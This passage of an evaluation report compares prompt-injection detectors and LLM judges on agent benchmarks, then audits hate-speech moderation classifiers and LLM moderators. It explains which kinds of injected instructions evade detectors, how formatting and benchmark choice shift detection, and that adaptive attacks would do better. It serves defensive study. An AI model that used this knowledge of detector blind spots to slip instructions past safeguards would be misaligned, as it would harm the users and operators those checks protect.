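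Liu started from the most downloaded prompt-injection detectors on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and added several released in 2026 for use in agents. Nearly all are small classifiers that read only the text. The detectors include PIGuard, from a lab at Washington University in St. Louis, and two generations of Meta's Prompt Guard. The newer models for agents include Horizon-Labs, Wolf Defender and Sheltron. According to its model card, Sheltron has 68 million parameters, and developers who use it must still enforce permissions at the point of action.

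The table gives each detector's false-positive rates at its default threshold and the share of harmless tasks it would block.

| Detector | Ordinary text | AgentDojo outputs | AgentDojo tasks blocked | τ-bench outputs | τ-bench tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JasperLS | 99.9% | 78.5% | 97.9% | 93.1% | 99.6% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 3.8% | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 80.3% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 5.8% | 31.9% | 53.6% | 4.8% | 9.3% |
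| PIGuard | 9.4% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 20.9% |
| Prismor | 57.7% | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% | 67.7% |
| Sheltron | 12.0% | 10.6% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 6.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.1% | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% |

The list would look worse if it included two detectors that Liu left out as unusable. Both flagged every README passage, and one also flagged the sentence "The weather is nice today."

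A test on ordinary prose would not have predicted these results. ProtectAI v2 flags 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails but two thirds of τ-bench's outputs. A test on one agent environment is a better guide to another. Liu compares how detectors rank by false-positive rate on AgentDojo and τ-bench, using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the detectors in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation is 0.67, so roughly five in six pairs of detectors come out in the same order on both.

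PIGuard's position is surprising because its developers set out to reduce false alarms. According to WashU's *Model developed in Ning Zhang lab recognized by Mozilla*, they had found that existing detectors did barely better than guessing on harmless text containing words common in attacks, and trained PIGuard to be less biased against those words. The flagged tool outputs in Liu's test contain no instructions, so such words are probably not the main cause of these false alarms.

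The formula for independent errors predicts that ProtectAI v2 and PIGuard would each block about 71% of AgentDojo tasks. That is close to the measured share for ProtectAI v2, but PIGuard blocked only 59.8%. Uneven task lengths can't explain most of that gap, because both detectors faced the same 97 tasks at almost the same false-positive rate. A likelier cause is that several of PIGuard's false alarms fell in the same tasks. Chance can't be ruled out, because the 95% interval for the share of tasks PIGuard blocks runs from 51% to 70%.

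Prompt Guard 1 shows the effect of clustering more clearly. It flags slightly more outputs than ProtectAI v2, and the formula predicts that it would block 74% of tasks, but it blocks 53.6%. A developer who chose the detector with the lower rate per output would pick ProtectAI v2, which blocks more tasks.

Even a small false-positive rate becomes a problem in long tasks. Horizon-Labs wrongly flagged 0.7% of τ-bench outputs. At that rate, it would block about 13% of tasks that read 20 such outputs, if errors were independent. Prompt Guard 2 and Wolf Defender flagged none of the 1,533 τ-bench outputs, which puts an upper limit of roughly 0.2% on their true rate there. That limit is still four times the 0.05% rate that such tasks require.

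A replay can show how many tasks a detector blocks, but not how an agent copes when the detector removes something. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that in live AgentDojo runs under attack, GPT-4o completed 60.9% of user tasks with no defence and 32.0% with a prompt-injection detector. Not all of that loss comes from false alarms, because a detector that correctly drops a poisoned file also drops anything in it that the agent needs, such as a bill it was supposed to pay.

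Liu's test doesn't cover monitors that check an agent's actions, which also raise false alarms. *ToolSafe* (2026) found that many guardrail models misclassify harmless tool calls as unsafe once an injection appears in the agent's history. So an agent that ignored the injection and continued its task correctly could still be stopped.

### The effect of formatting

Tool outputs differ from prose partly in their formatting. A YAML record pairs each value with a key, such as "message" before "Password updated." When Liu removed the keys from AgentDojo's outputs but kept the values, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, while its detection rate at the default threshold barely changed (73.1% to 74.3%). Stripping links, badges and HTML tables from READMEs cut PIGuard's false-positive rate on them from 24.6% to 5.6%, and ProtectAI v2's from 9.8% to 4.2%.

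Sheltron accepts a label that tells the model where a text came from. Labeling tool outputs as tool results instead of "other" reduced its false-positive rate from 85.6% to 4.4% on τ-bench and from 28.6% to 10.6% on AgentDojo. These fixes are easy to make, but they mostly help at the default threshold. Without the keys, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of AgentDojo injections at a 1% false-positive rate, and ProtectAI v2 caught 13.2%.

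If field names and line breaks can change a detector's error rate several times over, the exact percentages are unlikely to hold in real software. AgentDojo and τ-bench return tidy synthetic records, whereas real agents also read web pages, long documents and responses from outside services. Liu expects the relative results to hold, especially which detectors flag too much. That seems reasonable for the extreme cases but less certain for detectors a few points apart.

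### Detection depends on the benchmark

At a 1% false-positive rate on each test set, the detectors caught these shares of injections:

| Detector | AgentDojo, three templates | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Judge (Qwen2.5-7B) | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
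| Judge (Llama-3.1-8B) | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Sheltron, given the user's request | 9.0% | 65.4% | 8.0% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

PIGuard ranks first of the fifteen detectors on BIPIA and thirteenth on AgentDojo. Across all fifteen, the rank correlation between those two benchmarks is 0.01, so a detector's rank on BIPIA does not help predict its rank on AgentDojo. The correlation between AgentDojo and τ-bench is 0.28, too weak to distinguish from chance with so few detectors. Prismor and Sheltron nearly swap ranks.

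Changing the attack wording within AgentDojo had much less effect. On the five other templates, Horizon-Labs caught 87.9% of attacks and PIGuard caught 7.9%, and no detector's rate changed by more than about ten points. So the text around an injection seems to matter more than the attacker's wording, at least among AgentDojo's own templates.

An earlier paper, *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025), tested detectors on about 24,000 chat messages and application prompts, with no tool calls, and found that several performed far worse at low false-positive rates than their reputations suggested. At a 1% false-positive rate, ProtectAI v2 caught 2.0% of injections, Prompt Guard 1 caught 12.8% and InjecGuard caught 20.4%. Prompt Guard 1's makers had reported 71% at the same rate on their own data. Liu found that InjecGuard and PIGuard return identical scores, so the InjecGuard figure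 is effectively a fourth result for PIGuard, and it is far from the other three.

Jacob and colleagues also trained their own detector from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It caught 94.8% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, 65.3% at 0.1% and 47.5% at 0.05%. A task with 20 outputs needs the 0.05% rate if fewer than 1% of harmless runs may fail, and at that rate the detector misses about half of the attacks. Even the 47.5% figure is probably too high, because the training and test data came from different collections but both contained attacks built by the same four methods.

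Jacob and colleagues, like Liu, chose the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate using the same items they tested on, and they write that in retrospect they should have used separate data. Liu's best false-alarm and detection figures also come from different settings. Horizon-Labs flags no harmless AgentDojo output at its default threshold, so reaching a 1% false-alarm rate requires a looser one. A developer who uses the default threshold gets the zero false alarms but catches at most 82.2% of the attacks.

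The AgentDojo test has fewer distinct harmless items than its total of 585 suggests. Liu replayed the same 339 calls under three templates, which produced 1,017 items, 585 harmless and 432 injected. The counts imply that the same 195 outputs stayed unchanged each time, so the harmless set is those 195 outputs counted three times. A false alarm on one of them adds 0.5 percentage points to the false alarm rate, and false alarms on two bring it above 1%. The threshold therefore depends on which one or two harmless outputs a detector scores highest. For the Llama judge, which gives a few harmless outputs high scores, the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from 26.6% to 75.2%.

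Those 195 outputs are also easier for a detector than the other 144, which contain text that a third party could write, such as event descriptions. The test includes those 144 only with an attack added. PIGuard flags 20.0% of the 195 but 29.5% of all 339 clean outputs, so it flags about 42% of the 144 when they are clean. A threshold that holds false alarms to 1% on this test could therefore produce many more in use. The τ-bench test doesn't have this flaw, since its harmless examples include every clean output.

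None of these attacks adapts to the detector it faces, and Liu notes that adaptive attacks would lower every detection rate in the study.

### What the detectors had already seen

A high BIPIA score can influence which detector people install. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, a blog post by Mozilla.ai, compared open detectors on BIPIA's emails and tables and concluded that PIGuard was effective against indirect injection. The harmless items in that test were prompts from a different collection, WildGuardMix, so a classifier could have scored well just by telling emails and tables apart from prompts. On the email test, which had equal numbers of attacks and harmless items, PIGuard detected 96% of the attacks with 79% precision. It therefore flagged about a quarter of the harmless prompts, even though the post calls it permissive enough to let benign prompts through.

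PIGuard's developers published its training data, so Liu could check whether it overlapped with the BIPIA benchmark. He searched it for the opening characters of every BIPIA attack and every clean BIPIA document. It contained 1,116 BIPIA items, including 65 of the 75 text attacks in BIPIA's training half, 31% of the clean emails and 22% of the clean code contexts. It contained none of the attacks in the test half. PIGuard's detection rate was 95.1% on those attacks alone, only slightly below its 97.9% on the full set, presumably because the same people wrote both halves and planted the attacks in the same kinds of document. Training on one half and testing on the other is normal practice, but the resulting score mainly predicts how well a detector will do on similar BIPIA data.

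The same data included 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but only as short prompts, never inside tool outputs. When Liu planted all 62 in τ-bench product names, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing one of those 53 attacks and 55.8% of those containing one of the other nine. Nine attacks are too few to interpret such a small difference, but a large benefit from having seen the wording before would probably have been visible.

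Horizon-Labs, by contrast, leads on both agent benchmarks. Its developers trained it on structured tool outputs with planted instructions. Liu examined five of its public training datasets, which contain injections in documents and tool responses, and found no attacks from AgentDojo, BIPIA or InjecAgent. He concludes that a detector works on inputs that resemble its training inputs in form, whether or not its training included the particular attacks.

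The conclusion fits most of the table, but it rests on two audits that looked only for exact copies. No other developer published enough to check. Two detectors fit the conclusion badly. Prompt Guard 2's model card mentions no agent data, yet its 86M version keeps false alarms near zero and catches more than half of the injections on each agent benchmark. Sheltron's developers did train it on agent inputs, yet it catches only 20.1% of the injections on AgentDojo. Training on text similar in form to what agents read evidently helps, but something else in these models' training matters too.

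*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, provides stronger support. Fomin trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of an LLM, using 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text. The AUROC was 0.996 in the usual test, where training and test items come from the same datasets. It fell to 0.912 when he trained on all but one dataset and tested on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. Across four LLMs, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

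Many of Fomin's datasets contain only attacks or only harmless text, so a classifier can label a text correctly by recognising which dataset it came from. A separate classifier identified the right dataset 96.6% of the time. Recognising the dataset can make false alarms look rarer than they would be on unfamiliar text. A classifier trained partly on the Enron collection of business emails, all harmless, flagged 0.8% of new Enron emails, while one trained without Enron emails flagged 17.4%. An agent reading a company's mail would be much closer to the second situation.

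Fomin also tested two of the detectors from Liu's study. Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3% of indirect injections, between its BIPIA and AgentDojo results, at a false-positive rate of 0.4%. ProtectAI v2 caught 8% at a false-positive rate of 4.2%. ProtectAI v2 was therefore weak against indirect injection in both studies.

To reduce false alarms on single prompts, Shire and Kim trained detectors with added harmless examples that look like attacks. This almost eliminated false alarms on similar examples they had prepared themselves, but most false alarms remained on security-related prompts from public collections. A detector that scored above 0.98 on F1, a combined measure of precision and detection, still flagged about a third of those public prompts. No threshold allowed any of the three detectors they trained to keep an F1 of at least 0.95 while flagging no more than 10% of the public prompts.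 Those prompts are deliberately difficult, so the rates don't estimate how often false alarms occur in ordinary use.

### Does knowing the task help?

In the study, Liu's judges are the detectors that compare content with the user's task. Each judge is a model asked whether a tool output tries to steer the assistant beyond the user's request, and its score is the probability it gives to answering "Yes" relative to "No". At a 1% false-positive rate, the judges caught between 54% and 78% of injections on the two agent benchmarks. They caught far more than PIGuard or ProtectAI v2 on AgentDojo, but fewer than Horizon-Labs and Wolf Defender on both benchmarks. Each check requires a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

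Memorised test items are unlikely to explain the Llama judge's result. Its training data ends in December 2023, six months before AgentDojo came out.

The comparison doesn't show whether task information helps, because the judges differ from Horizon-Labs in two ways. They see the request, which Horizon-Labs does not, and they lack its special training. Running the same judge without the request would have isolated the effect, but Liu reports no such run.

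Only Sheltron could be compared directly with and without the user's request, because it can take the request in a separate input field. Adding the request raised its AUROC on AgentDojo from 0.86 to 0.91, meaning it ranked attacks above harmless outputs more often. But the share of attacks it caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 20.1% to 9.0%. At the default threshold, it also wrongly flagged far more harmless outputs: 26.0% instead of 10.6% on AgentDojo, and 69.7% instead of 4.4% on τ-bench. Sheltron's model card doesn't document this use of the field, and Liu suspects the model wasn't trained for it. The result is a reason not to add the request to a classifier that wasn't built to use it, but it has little bearing on detectors such as AlignSentinel that are trained to compare content with the stated task.

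The two judges may also not be typical of models used as judges. Both are small, and Liu compressed their weights to 4 bits to save memory, although a check on the Qwen model found little difference from the uncompressed version. A larger model might do better. The closest figure for a larger model is the 58.45% that OpenAI reports for GPT-5 on its newer test, but the results are hard to compare because that test has few harmless conversations and uses a different prompt.

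The wording of the question may matter more than the model's size. Fomin gave four different prompts to the same Llama-3.1-8B model that Liu used and had it sort indirect injections from harmless text:

| Prompt given to the judge | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request to classify the text as safe or unsafe | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Names indirect injection as the thing to look for | 23.5% | 0.5% |
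| Adds three worked examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Asks the model to act as a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

The second prompt does better than the first on both types of error, so the prompts differ in more than how strict they are. The fourth flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails from BIPIA, despite otherwise impressive results. Unlike Liu's judges, Fomin's did not compare content with the task, but Liu's results probably also depend on the prompt. Liu tried only one, so his 54–78% applies only to that prompt with those two models.

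### Which attacks get through

BIPIA groups its attacks by goal. Task-irrelevant attacks are meant to make the agent do an unrelated but harmless task. Task-relevant attacks change how the agent answers the user's question, for instance by having it reverse the text. Other groups cover targeted attacks and two kinds of attack through code.

PIGuard, which had BIPIA training, caught 93% of task-irrelevant injections, Prompt Guard 1 caught 39%, and no other detector or judge caught more than 20%. The judges' low rates are surprising, because an unrelated task is the most obvious kind of mismatch with the user's request, and Liu's prompt includes a question about tasks the user did not request. The judges may have missed these injections because the prompt also includes an instruction to ignore ordinary requests between people, and a mild instruction in the middle of an email can look like one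 of those requests. Liu did not vary the wording to test this.

The detectors differed on the remaining groups. Sheltron caught 87% of task-relevant and 88% of targeted injections, but only 16% of active code attacks, in which the planted code does something harmful when it runs. The Qwen judge caught 61% of active code attacks but only 1% of task-relevant ones. Its prompt is a likely cause of that low rate, because it asks about new actions or tasks, and a reversed answer is neither. A broader question might catch such attacks but raise more false alarms on text that offers advice about how to answer.

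Some misses do more harm than others. An agent that performs a pointless extra task wastes some time, while one that runs an attacker's code may leak data or damage a system. A single detection rate weights both misses equally, so a developer would need a separate rate for each attack goal to judge whether a detector covers the actions their agent can take.

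## What do outside tests of moderation systems show about context?

Auditors of content moderation usually report errors separately for each kind of text and each group it mentions, because an overall rate doesn't show which groups have harmless posts removed and which are left unprotected. They use three main black-box methods: writing short test cases that pair a hateful sentence with a similarly worded harmless one, sorting labelled datasets by target group, and changing a single identity term in a sentence to compare the scores. Between 2020 and 2024, all three methods pointed to the same weakness in commercial classifiers, which reacted more to particular words than to how a sentence used them. Newer language models do much better on short contrasting cases but still struggle with reclaimed slurs.

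### Short cases that contrast

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote the 3,728 short texts in *HateCheck* and grouped them into 29 functional tests, each of which checks one ability. They chose the abilities from earlier research and from interviews with 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate. Several interviewees complained that moderation systems flag people who quote abuse in order to condemn it. Eighteen of the tests contain hateful texts, and the other eleven contain harmless texts with similar wording. For example, one test includes "I hate immigrants" and another includes "I love immigrants". Most of the texts come from templates with a blank for the group, so the same sentence appears about women, Muslims and five other groups.

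Röttger and colleagues ran the tests on two commercial services, Perspective (from Google's sister company Jigsaw) and SiftNinja (from Two Hat). The table shows the share of cases each service classified correctly.

| What the test contains | Correct label | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate with profanity | hateful | 100.0% | 1.4% |
| Profanity without hate | harmless | 98.0% | 100.0% |
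| Hate expressed with a slur | hateful | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Reclaimed slurs | harmless | 28.4% | 18.5% |
| Hate by negation ("[group] lives do not matter") | hateful | 96.4% | 2.9% |
| Negated hate ("No [group] deserves to die") | harmless | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | harmless | 15.6% | 79.8% |

Perspective could tell hateful swearing from ordinary swearing, so it was doing more than matching a list of rude words. But it failed almost completely on negated hate, where one small word makes a hateful statement harmless. SiftNinja scored 96.2% on the same test because it flagged very little, and it also let through nearly all the hateful cases in the row above. If the test had included only harmless texts, SiftNinja would have scored well despite missing those cases.

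Over the whole suite, Perspective correctly classified 89.5% of hateful cases and 48.2% of harmless ones, or 76.6% of all cases. A rule that flagged everything would have scored 68.8%, the share of cases that are hateful.

A failed functional test is good evidence of a specific weakness. A pass is weaker evidence, since the service may still fail on wording that the test doesn't include, and Röttger and colleagues warn against treating good results as a sign of general strength. The scores are also a poor guide to how often users meet these errors, because the researchers decided how many cases of each kind to write. The texts average nine words and stand alone, so HateCheck can test whether a classifier correctly uses the rest of a sentence, but not whether it correctly uses information about the speaker, the conversation or the platform.

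Contrasting cases are also hard to translate. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which adapts *HateCheck* to ten other languages, omits reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalent. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) extends functional tests to low-resource languages of Southeast Asia, such as Tamil and Indonesian, and applies them to recent language models.

### Labelled datasets, broken down by group

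Functional tests use sentences that researchers wrote for testing. Hartmann and colleagues sent moderation services four existing datasets to see how they handle a wider range of text. Civil Comments contains long comments, 48 words on average, and HateXplain contains short, explicit posts. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) concentrates on stereotypes and implied insults. ToxiGen, which is partly machine-written, contains coded hate that avoids slurs. The researchers ran these comparisons in March and April 2024 and repeated them in June and July with consistent results.

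Each cell gives the FPR, followed by the share of hateful texts that the service missed.

| Service | ToxiGen | SBIC | Civil Comments | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.2% / 51.9% | 12.9% / 25.1% | 7.5% / 8.1% | 44.2% / 20.0% |
| Google Natural Language | 39.1% / 35.5% | 50.3% / 22.4% | 58.4% / 1.8% | 76.8% / 4.0% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 16.4% / 63.9% | 32.0% / 42.0% | 20.4% / 28.1% | 61.2% / 10.3% |
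| OpenAI moderation | published figures inconsistent | 9.0% / 53.4% | 17.1% / 25.6% | 41.1% / 8.9% |
| Perspective | 1.2% / 75.4% | 21.8% / 55.0% | 3.3% / 20.9% | 42.3% / 20.6% |

Perspective wrongly flagged 1.2% of ToxiGen's harmless statements but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. The same, unchanged service wrongly flagged 42.3% of HateXplain's harmless posts. ToxiGen's hateful statements mostly lack the words that trigger Perspective, while many of HateXplain's harmless posts contain them. All five services wrongly flagged a large share of HateXplain's harmless posts, from 41% for OpenAI to 77% for Google.

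Perspective had its highest AUROC, 0.972, on Civil Comments, a dataset published by its developer, Jigsaw. Jigsaw reports values between 0.97 and 0.99 in its documentation. The AUROC fell to 0.829 on ToxiGen, 0.739 on SBIC and 0.702 on HateXplain. Much like the injection detectors with BIPIA, Perspective did best on data close to its developer's own.

Hartmann and colleagues then sorted the texts by the group they mention. ToxiGen supplied 400 statements about Jewish people, 200 of them harmless. Google's service flagged 385 of the 400, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the harmless ones. Its FPR reached 99% for some groups, compared with 39.1% on ToxiGen as a whole. A Jewish community forum that relied on the overall figure would expect to lose about four in ten harmless posts, but it would lose nearly all of them if its posts resembled ToxiGen's.

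The researchers compared groups using a "pinned" AUROC. They built a separate test set for each group, with half the texts about that group and half drawn at random from the whole dataset, so that all the sets had a similar background. On ToxiGen, Perspective scored 0.90 for texts about women but 0.73 for LGBTQIA+ people and 0.72 for Latinx people. Google scored 0.41 for disabled people, which is worse than guessing.

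These breakdowns show how large an error is on a particular collection, but not whether the group's name caused it, because texts about different groups also differ in topic, wording and difficulty. If the harmless statements about one group include more quotations of abuse, that group's FPR will rise even for a classifier that ignores identity terms.

### Changing a single word

The third method removes that difficulty by holding the sentence constant. Hartmann and colleagues compiled 34 pairs of neutral terms, each of which sets a marginalised group against a dominant one. A pair might differ only in "gay" and "straight". They swapped the terms in simple template sentences, which gave 25,738 sentence pairs, and in real posts from HateXplain, which gave another 9,190. For each pair they calculated:

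difference = score with the dominant term − score with the marginalised term

A negative difference means the marginalised group's name raised the hate score. The average difference was −0.24 for "gay" and related terms, and −0.05 for the broader LGBTQ+ label. On a scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.24 would raise a harmless sentence's score from 0.30 to 0.54, past a threshold of 0.5.

LGBTQIA+ terms as a whole had the strongest negative difference, which appeared for every service in both sets of sentences. The differences for women and Black people were fairly small. Terms for Latinx people usually received lower scores than "white", which may explain why services missed more of the hate aimed at them. OpenAI's service had the smallest differences overall. Amazon's had the largest, for Muslim and Jewish terms, but these disappeared in sentences that were already hateful. Hartmann and colleagues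 think differences were generally smaller in hateful text because a score close to 1 has little room to rise.

A swap comes close to proving cause, because nothing else in the sentence changes. It also needs no label, since the auditor only has to accept that the two versions deserve the same score. But it can't show which score is right, or whether the difference would change any decision. Some swaps also change the meaning, because a remark that is bland about one group may repeat a stereotype about another. The researchers preferred short, explicit sentences because this is less likely in them. Their results may therefore not carry over to longer or subtler text.

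Google's results show why an audit needs more than one method. Its system had high error rates on texts about Muslims, so the researchers expected a large effect when they swapped in Muslim terms, but they did not find one. They suggest that other words in the same texts, such as "Islam", caused the errors.

### Words that stand in for meaning

Hartmann and colleagues used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to find out how much each word contributed to the services' hate scores. They hid different combinations of words, recorded how the score changed when they put each word back, and averaged the changes.

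Suppose a service gives the invented text "gay neighbours" a score of 0.5, "gay" alone 0.6, "neighbours" alone 0.1 and a blank text 0.1. Adding "gay" raises the score by 0.5 if it comes first and by 0.4 if it comes second, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is 0.45. Adding "neighbours" changes the score by 0 if it comes first and by −0.1 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is −0.05. The two values add up to 0.4, the difference between the scores of the full text and the blank one.

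The number of combinations grows quickly with text length, so the researchers applied the method only to texts that the services had misclassified, which still took more than a million queries. In harmless texts that a service had flagged, names of groups and religions often contributed most, making up 26 of the 50 most influential words for Google. In hateful texts that a service had passed, friendly words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" lowered the score. Because the analysis covers only errors, it does not show how much the same words contributed to correct decisions.

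Two of the researchers also read a sample of 928 false alarms and 1,086 misses and sorted them by cause. Neutral sentences that only named a group made up 6–27% of false alarms, depending on the service. Counter-speech made up 6–9% and reclaimed language up to 10%. Implicit hate was usually the largest category of misses, at 19–28%. Another 8–15% of misses referred to the target by an unfamiliar or indirect name.

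A classifier can make all of these errors by treating a group's name as a sign of hate. In HateXplain, 85% of the sentences containing the neutral group names used in the swaps were labeled hateful, so a classifier trained on such data can get most of its answers right with this shortcut. It will then flag counter-speech and reclaimed slurs, which contain the same names and insults. It will also miss a ToxiGen statement that ties people's worth to the melanin in their skin, because the sentence contains neither a slur nor a group's name. Making such a classifier stricter cannot catch more coded hate without also flagging more counter-speech.

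Most commercial services keep their training data secret, so the shortcut is inferred from their outputs. It would explain why the same service can both flag harmless content and miss harmful content, which a service that was merely too strict or too lenient would not do.

### Thresholds and disputed labels

Some of the measured errors may come from the auditors' choices, such as the threshold. On ToxiGen, Perspective ranked texts fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.829, but classified only 61.6% of them correctly. The 75.4% miss rate applies to only one threshold, and a website might use a lower one. Perspective's developers give customers some guidance on what different scores mean, but Hartmann and colleagues found that most providers give customers little help in choosing a threshold.

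No threshold would let Google's service reliably separate the hateful posts in HateXplain from the harmless ones. Its AUROC was 0.522, so it ranked hateful posts above harmless ones only slightly more often than chance would. Thresholds don't explain the word-swapping results either, because those compare the scores directly.

The results also depend on the choice of category. The services return scores for several differently defined categories, and the researchers took the highest score among those that best matched each dataset, which can only increase the number of flags at a given threshold. Words such as "weapon", "drunk" and "tax" contributed strongly to Google's false alarms, as would be expected if the service flags sensitive subjects as well as abuse. In that case, some of Google's errors arose because the test counted flags for sensitive subjects as flags for hate.

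People also disagree about the labels, which can explain some of the errors but not most of them. Hartmann and colleagues tried to limit this disagreement by using only texts on which at least three annotators agreed. When the two researchers read the errors, they still thought the service was right and the label wrong in some cases, and they marked others "unsure". Together these made up 11–24% of false alarms and 19–30% of misses, although the "unsure" category also includes texts whose label was clear but whose cause of error was not. Even without that share of its misses, Perspective would still miss well over half of ToxiGen's hateful statements.

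The two readers agreed only moderately on why an error had occurred. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.61 for false alarms and 0.59 for misses, even without the texts that either reader had marked as unsure. The percentages for individual causes are therefore rough.

HateCheck's annotators agreed far more, scoring 0.93 on a comparable measure (Fleiss' kappa), partly because Röttger and colleagues left out contentious cases. They wrote no tests for humour, because their interviewees couldn't agree on when a joke is hateful, and they removed 173 cases linked to templates on which the annotators had disagreed. HateCheck's labels are therefore reliable, but it leaves out the cases where context is hardest to judge. High agreement on a test set doesn't show how clear ordinary posts are.

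### What has happened to the five services

The 2024 measurements are now mostly of historical interest. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will shut down after 31 December 2026, and its operators won't help customers move to another service. Microsoft deprecated Azure Content Moderator in February 2024, a month before the audit began, and will retire it on 15 March 2027. Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions* describes a replacement that covers more languages and grades text by severity in classes such as hate and violence, so the old error rates don't apply to it.

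The other three services remain available. Amazon and Google Cloud still document their text-checking functions, *DetectToxicContent* and *Moderate text*. Amazon has closed a related feature that classifies unsafe prompts to new customers, but toxicity detection remains open to them. OpenAI still runs its moderation service, now with a newer model. Anyone choosing among the three in late 2026 would need new measurements, because providers can change a model without changing the service's name.

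### Do language models read context better?

Many platforms are switching from classifiers of this kind to large language models, which can follow a written policy. These models do much better on short contrasting cases. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) gave HateCheck to four of them in September 2026: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of hateful and harmless cases that a model gets right, ranged from 0.953 to 0.966. Perspective's 2020 results give 0.69 on the same measure. HateCheck's cases have been public for years, so the models may have seen some of them in training, which could explain part of the gain, though probably not all of it.

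The remaining errors are uneven. Wang and Song took 421 templates that appear with all seven groups and measured how much more often a model fails on one group than on the others in the same sentence. For group g, with T for the set of templates and G for the set of groups, the excess error is:

Δ(g) = (1 / |T|) × Σ [ e(t, g) − average of e(t, h) over the other groups h ], over all t in T

Here e(t, g) is 1 if the model gets template t wrong for group g, and 0 otherwise. A template that the model gets wrong only for women adds 1 to the sum for women, and one that it gets wrong for every group adds 0. Since the templates have known labels, this method shows both whether swapping the group word changes the model's answer and which answer is wrong.

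Hy4 missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek missed them 4.4 points more often. The models' written reasons also differed by group. When Hy4 missed a statement about women, it often described the statement as personal dislike or as aimed at one individual, but described the same sentence about another group as an attack on that group. This happened in 22 of 30 missed templates. A model's written reason may not reflect how it reached its answer, but it does show which criterion the model cited. Adding HateCheck's definition, which names sex as a protected characteristic, to the prompt didn't close the gap.

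False alarms followed a different pattern. The differences between groups largely disappeared when Wang and Song compared identical sentences. Those differences came mainly from reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. The models had trouble with this use of slurs, but a breakdown by group alone would have suggested that they were biased against mentions of those groups.

All four models made the same mistake 9.5 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. These shared errors were concentrated in abuse aimed at individuals, which HateCheck counts as harmless unless it attacks someone as a member of a protected group. The models used a broader definition of hate speech. An auditor could count their answers as errors or as a reasonable disagreement about the definition, and running more models wouldn't show which is right.

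Reclaimed slurs in social media posts are much harder to judge. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight systems on 300 posts that each contain one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community labeled each post. Four of the systems were general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and four were built for moderation. Agreement with the majority of annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. For the n-word, almost every system scored below zero, and the best reached only 0.04. As a group, the moderation systems did no better than the general-purpose models. WildGuard, which was designed to detect harmful requests to chatbots, flagged every reclaimed use.

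These results can't show how the newest models would do, because all the general-purpose models tested are at least a generation old and three of the four are small. The corpus is also small, and the annotators often disagreed. About 59% of the posts contain reclaimed uses, so a system that always answered "reclaimed" would be right about that often. Among the general-purpose models, only GPT-4o did better, and only with a longer prompt that defined reclaimed and derogatory use.

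Chance and Chang conclude that definitions change models' justifications more than their decisions. The longer prompt raised F1 for GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but lowered it for Llama 3.1. ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, improved from 0.45 to 0.64 when they added a line to its policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. The average probability it assigned to a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang interpret this as the model becoming more lenient overall, which risks letting more abuse through, although the larger fall for reclaimed posts means it could also have become slightly better at telling the two apart.

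Besides changing the definitions, the longer prompt told the models that the author belonged to the group that reclaimed the word. The annotators had to assume this, but the short prompt left it out. Some of the disagreement under the short prompt may therefore come from asking people and models different questions, and some of the later improvement from telling the models who was speaking. A third prompt that stated only the speaker's group would have separated the effect of this information from that of the definitions.

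## What do appeals, published accuracy figures and statutory audits show?

Outside testers choose the texts they send to a moderation service, so they can't measure how often it errs on what people actually post. Evidence about live decisions comes from appeals bodies, platforms' own published figures, and audits required by law. All three have produced public records under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online platforms. Appeals show individual mistakes, including harmful posts that a platform left up, but not how common those mistakes are. Published figures give error rates for millions of decisions, but platforms appear to count errors in different ways. Auditors mostly check whether a platform reported what the law requires, and a platform can pass even if its classifiers perform badly.

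### Appeals against platforms' decisions

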